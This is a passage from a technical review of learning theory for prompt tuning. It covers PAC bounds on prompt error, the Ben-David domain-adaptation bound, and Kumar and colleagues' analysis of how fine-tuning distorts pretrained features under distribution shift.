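true error ≤ sample error + √( (L · ln T + ln(1/δ)) / 2N )

This single-prompt version needs only about 5,300 examples to keep the gap within 10 points for the same ten-token prompt.

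Akinwande and colleagues improve on this bound by accounting for how natural the prompt is. They replace L · ln T, which treats every string of tokens as equally likely, with −ln P(prompt), where P is the probability a language model gives the prompt. An ordinary sentence is much more probable than a random string, so it needs fewer examples. They tested this on CLIP, an image-text model. On ImageNet, which has over a million images, the bound was 32% error, within 6 points of the actual test error.

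Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, report that even this bound is too loose to be informative with fewer than about 1,000 examples. They tighten it by measuring the prompt's probability after a sentence that describes the task. On a hate-speech dataset, an automatic search using this version of the bound chose the prompt "Is this hate speech?" The bound on the prompt's error was 46.8%, and its test error was 11.2%. The guarantee is weak, since random guessing would give 50% error, but it was computed from at most 160 examples.

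The search was more useful than the guarantee. When Madras and colleagues searched for accuracy alone, they got a long prompt with 8.7% error on the sample and 14.1% on the test set. The short question had a higher error on the sample, 13.1%, but a lower error on the test set. These results come from one dataset and one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Akinwande and colleagues note that soft prompts are harder to analyse because their values are continuous, so there is no list of candidates to count. One can instead count the settings that a computer can store, but this greatly overstates the risk of overfitting. The default T5-XXL prompt has 409,600 32-bit numbers, so the formula above would require about 450 million examples for a 10-point guarantee, and prompt tuning does well with far fewer.

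All of these bounds assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the sample, so they don't apply when the domain changes. For example, they don't cover the move from IMDB to SST, where Leidinger and colleagues' best IMDB prompt failed.

### Error on a new domain

The standard result on changed domains comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains* (a different Ben-David from the one who worked on PADA). It concerns tasks with two classes. Let H be the set of classifiers that a training method could produce. For every classifier h in H:

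target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ · d + λ

The divergence, d, is twice the largest difference between the two domains in how often two classifiers in H disagree. If the pair with the largest difference gives different labels to 5% of source texts and 25% of target texts, then d = 0.4.

The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. With a source error of 8%, d = 0.4 and λ = 3%, the target error is at most 8 + 20 + 3 = 31%.

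The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ:

1. On the target, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus how often the two disagree.
2. They disagree on the target at most ½ · d more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they disagree at most as often as h is wrong plus how often h* is wrong.

Adding these up gives the bound. Estimating d from samples adds a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

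One can estimate d from unlabelled text, much as Jia and Zhang did by measuring how easily a classifier could tell their source domains apart, but estimating λ requires target labels. If the boundary between labels differs between two datasets, as it may for MNLI and SICK, no classifier does well on both, and λ is large whatever the method.

#### Tests on Amazon reviews

Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on reviews from five Amazon departments, always with clothing as the target, using linear classifiers on counts of words and word pairs. More distant source departments gave higher target error, as the theory predicts. The calculated limits on that error were not usable, since the estimated distance alone was well above one half for books and DVDs.

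They also worked out how to weight source and target examples when some target labels are available. For a classifier of this size and a divergence typical of these reviews, once there are about 3,130 labelled target reviews, the bound is lowest with no source data, even if unlimited source data is available.

#### What freezing the model could change

If fine-tuning can produce every classifier that a soft prompt can, and others besides, then freezing the model makes H smaller. The divergence is a maximum over pairs of classifiers in H, so it falls or stays the same. The best joint error is a minimum over H, so it rises or stays the same, and the source error may rise too. Prompt tuning should therefore help when some soft prompt makes the frozen model work well on both domains, and hurt when none does.

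In the SQuAD experiment by Lester and colleagues, the two methods had almost the same source error, so any real advantage for prompt tuning, such as the 12.5 points on TextbookQA, would have to come from the bound's other two terms. However, the bound applies only by analogy, because question answering is not a two-class task.

A smaller upper limit also does not guarantee a smaller error. A model with billions of trainable weights can separate almost any two sets of texts, which puts d near its maximum of 2 and makes the bound for fine-tuning uninformative. Measured values would make the comparison more useful. One could train two soft prompts to agree on source texts and disagree as much as possible on target texts, then do the same with two fine-tuned models. If the soft prompts disagreed much less on the target texts, that would be direct evidence for the frozen-model explanation.

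### How fine-tuning can distort features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) give a more specific reason why changing the weights might hurt. They compare fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained model and trains only a new final layer.

A simple example is a model that combines two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, into one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by a final weight v. The right answer is always x₁ + x₂, and pre-training has found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. In the source domain, x₂ is always zero.

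Linear probing changes only v, which moves to 1, and the model is then right everywhere. Fine-tuning changes both v and b₁, but not b₂, because x₂ is zero in every training example. If v starts at 0, training stops at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. Their product is 1, so the model is right on the source, but its formula is now x₁ + 0.79x₂. If v starts at 3, the formula becomes x₁ + 2.85x₂. Both models are wrong whenever x₂ is nonzero, so testing on source data can't detect the error.

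Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks, assuming that the pretrained features are good and that the target contains directions absent from the training data. As the features approach perfection, the error of linear probing on the new domain becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning, even if fine-tuning is stopped early.

They then tested real image models on ten shifts, such as from sketches to photographs. The table gives average accuracy.

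| Method | Source | New distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning did better than linear probing on only two of the ten shifts, both near-copies of the source. It could also do better when the pretrained features were poorer. The third method works because the final layer is already good when fine-tuning starts, so fine-tuning changes the features little.

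The direct evidence of distortion is weaker. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of source images by 0.0188 on average and those of new images by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning moved both by about 0.001.

#### Whether this applies to prompts

Linear probing leaves the features of every input unchanged, while a soft prompt changes the vectors inside the model even though the weights stay fixed. The proof therefore doesn't cover prompt tuning, and Kumar and colleagues tested only images. Still, by analogy, one would expect prompt tuning to beat fine-tuning when the shift is large and the pretrained model is good, and to have no advantage when the shift is small.

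Results on text are mixed. Peng and colleagues found a gain from freezing the weights, but Awadalla and colleagues found no general benefit. Of the methods Li and Liang tested, training only the top two layers of GPT-2 is the closest to linear probing. It did badly on both seen and unseen topics, so it may just be a poor way to train a text generator.

The theory also makes a prediction about prompt-based fine-tuning. Fine-tuning distorts the features when the final layer starts out wrong. Label words give the model a sensible starting point, so a template should protect the features just as linear probing before fine-tuning does. If so, the template's advantage over a classification head should grow under domain shift, but Waldis and colleagues found that it barely grew.
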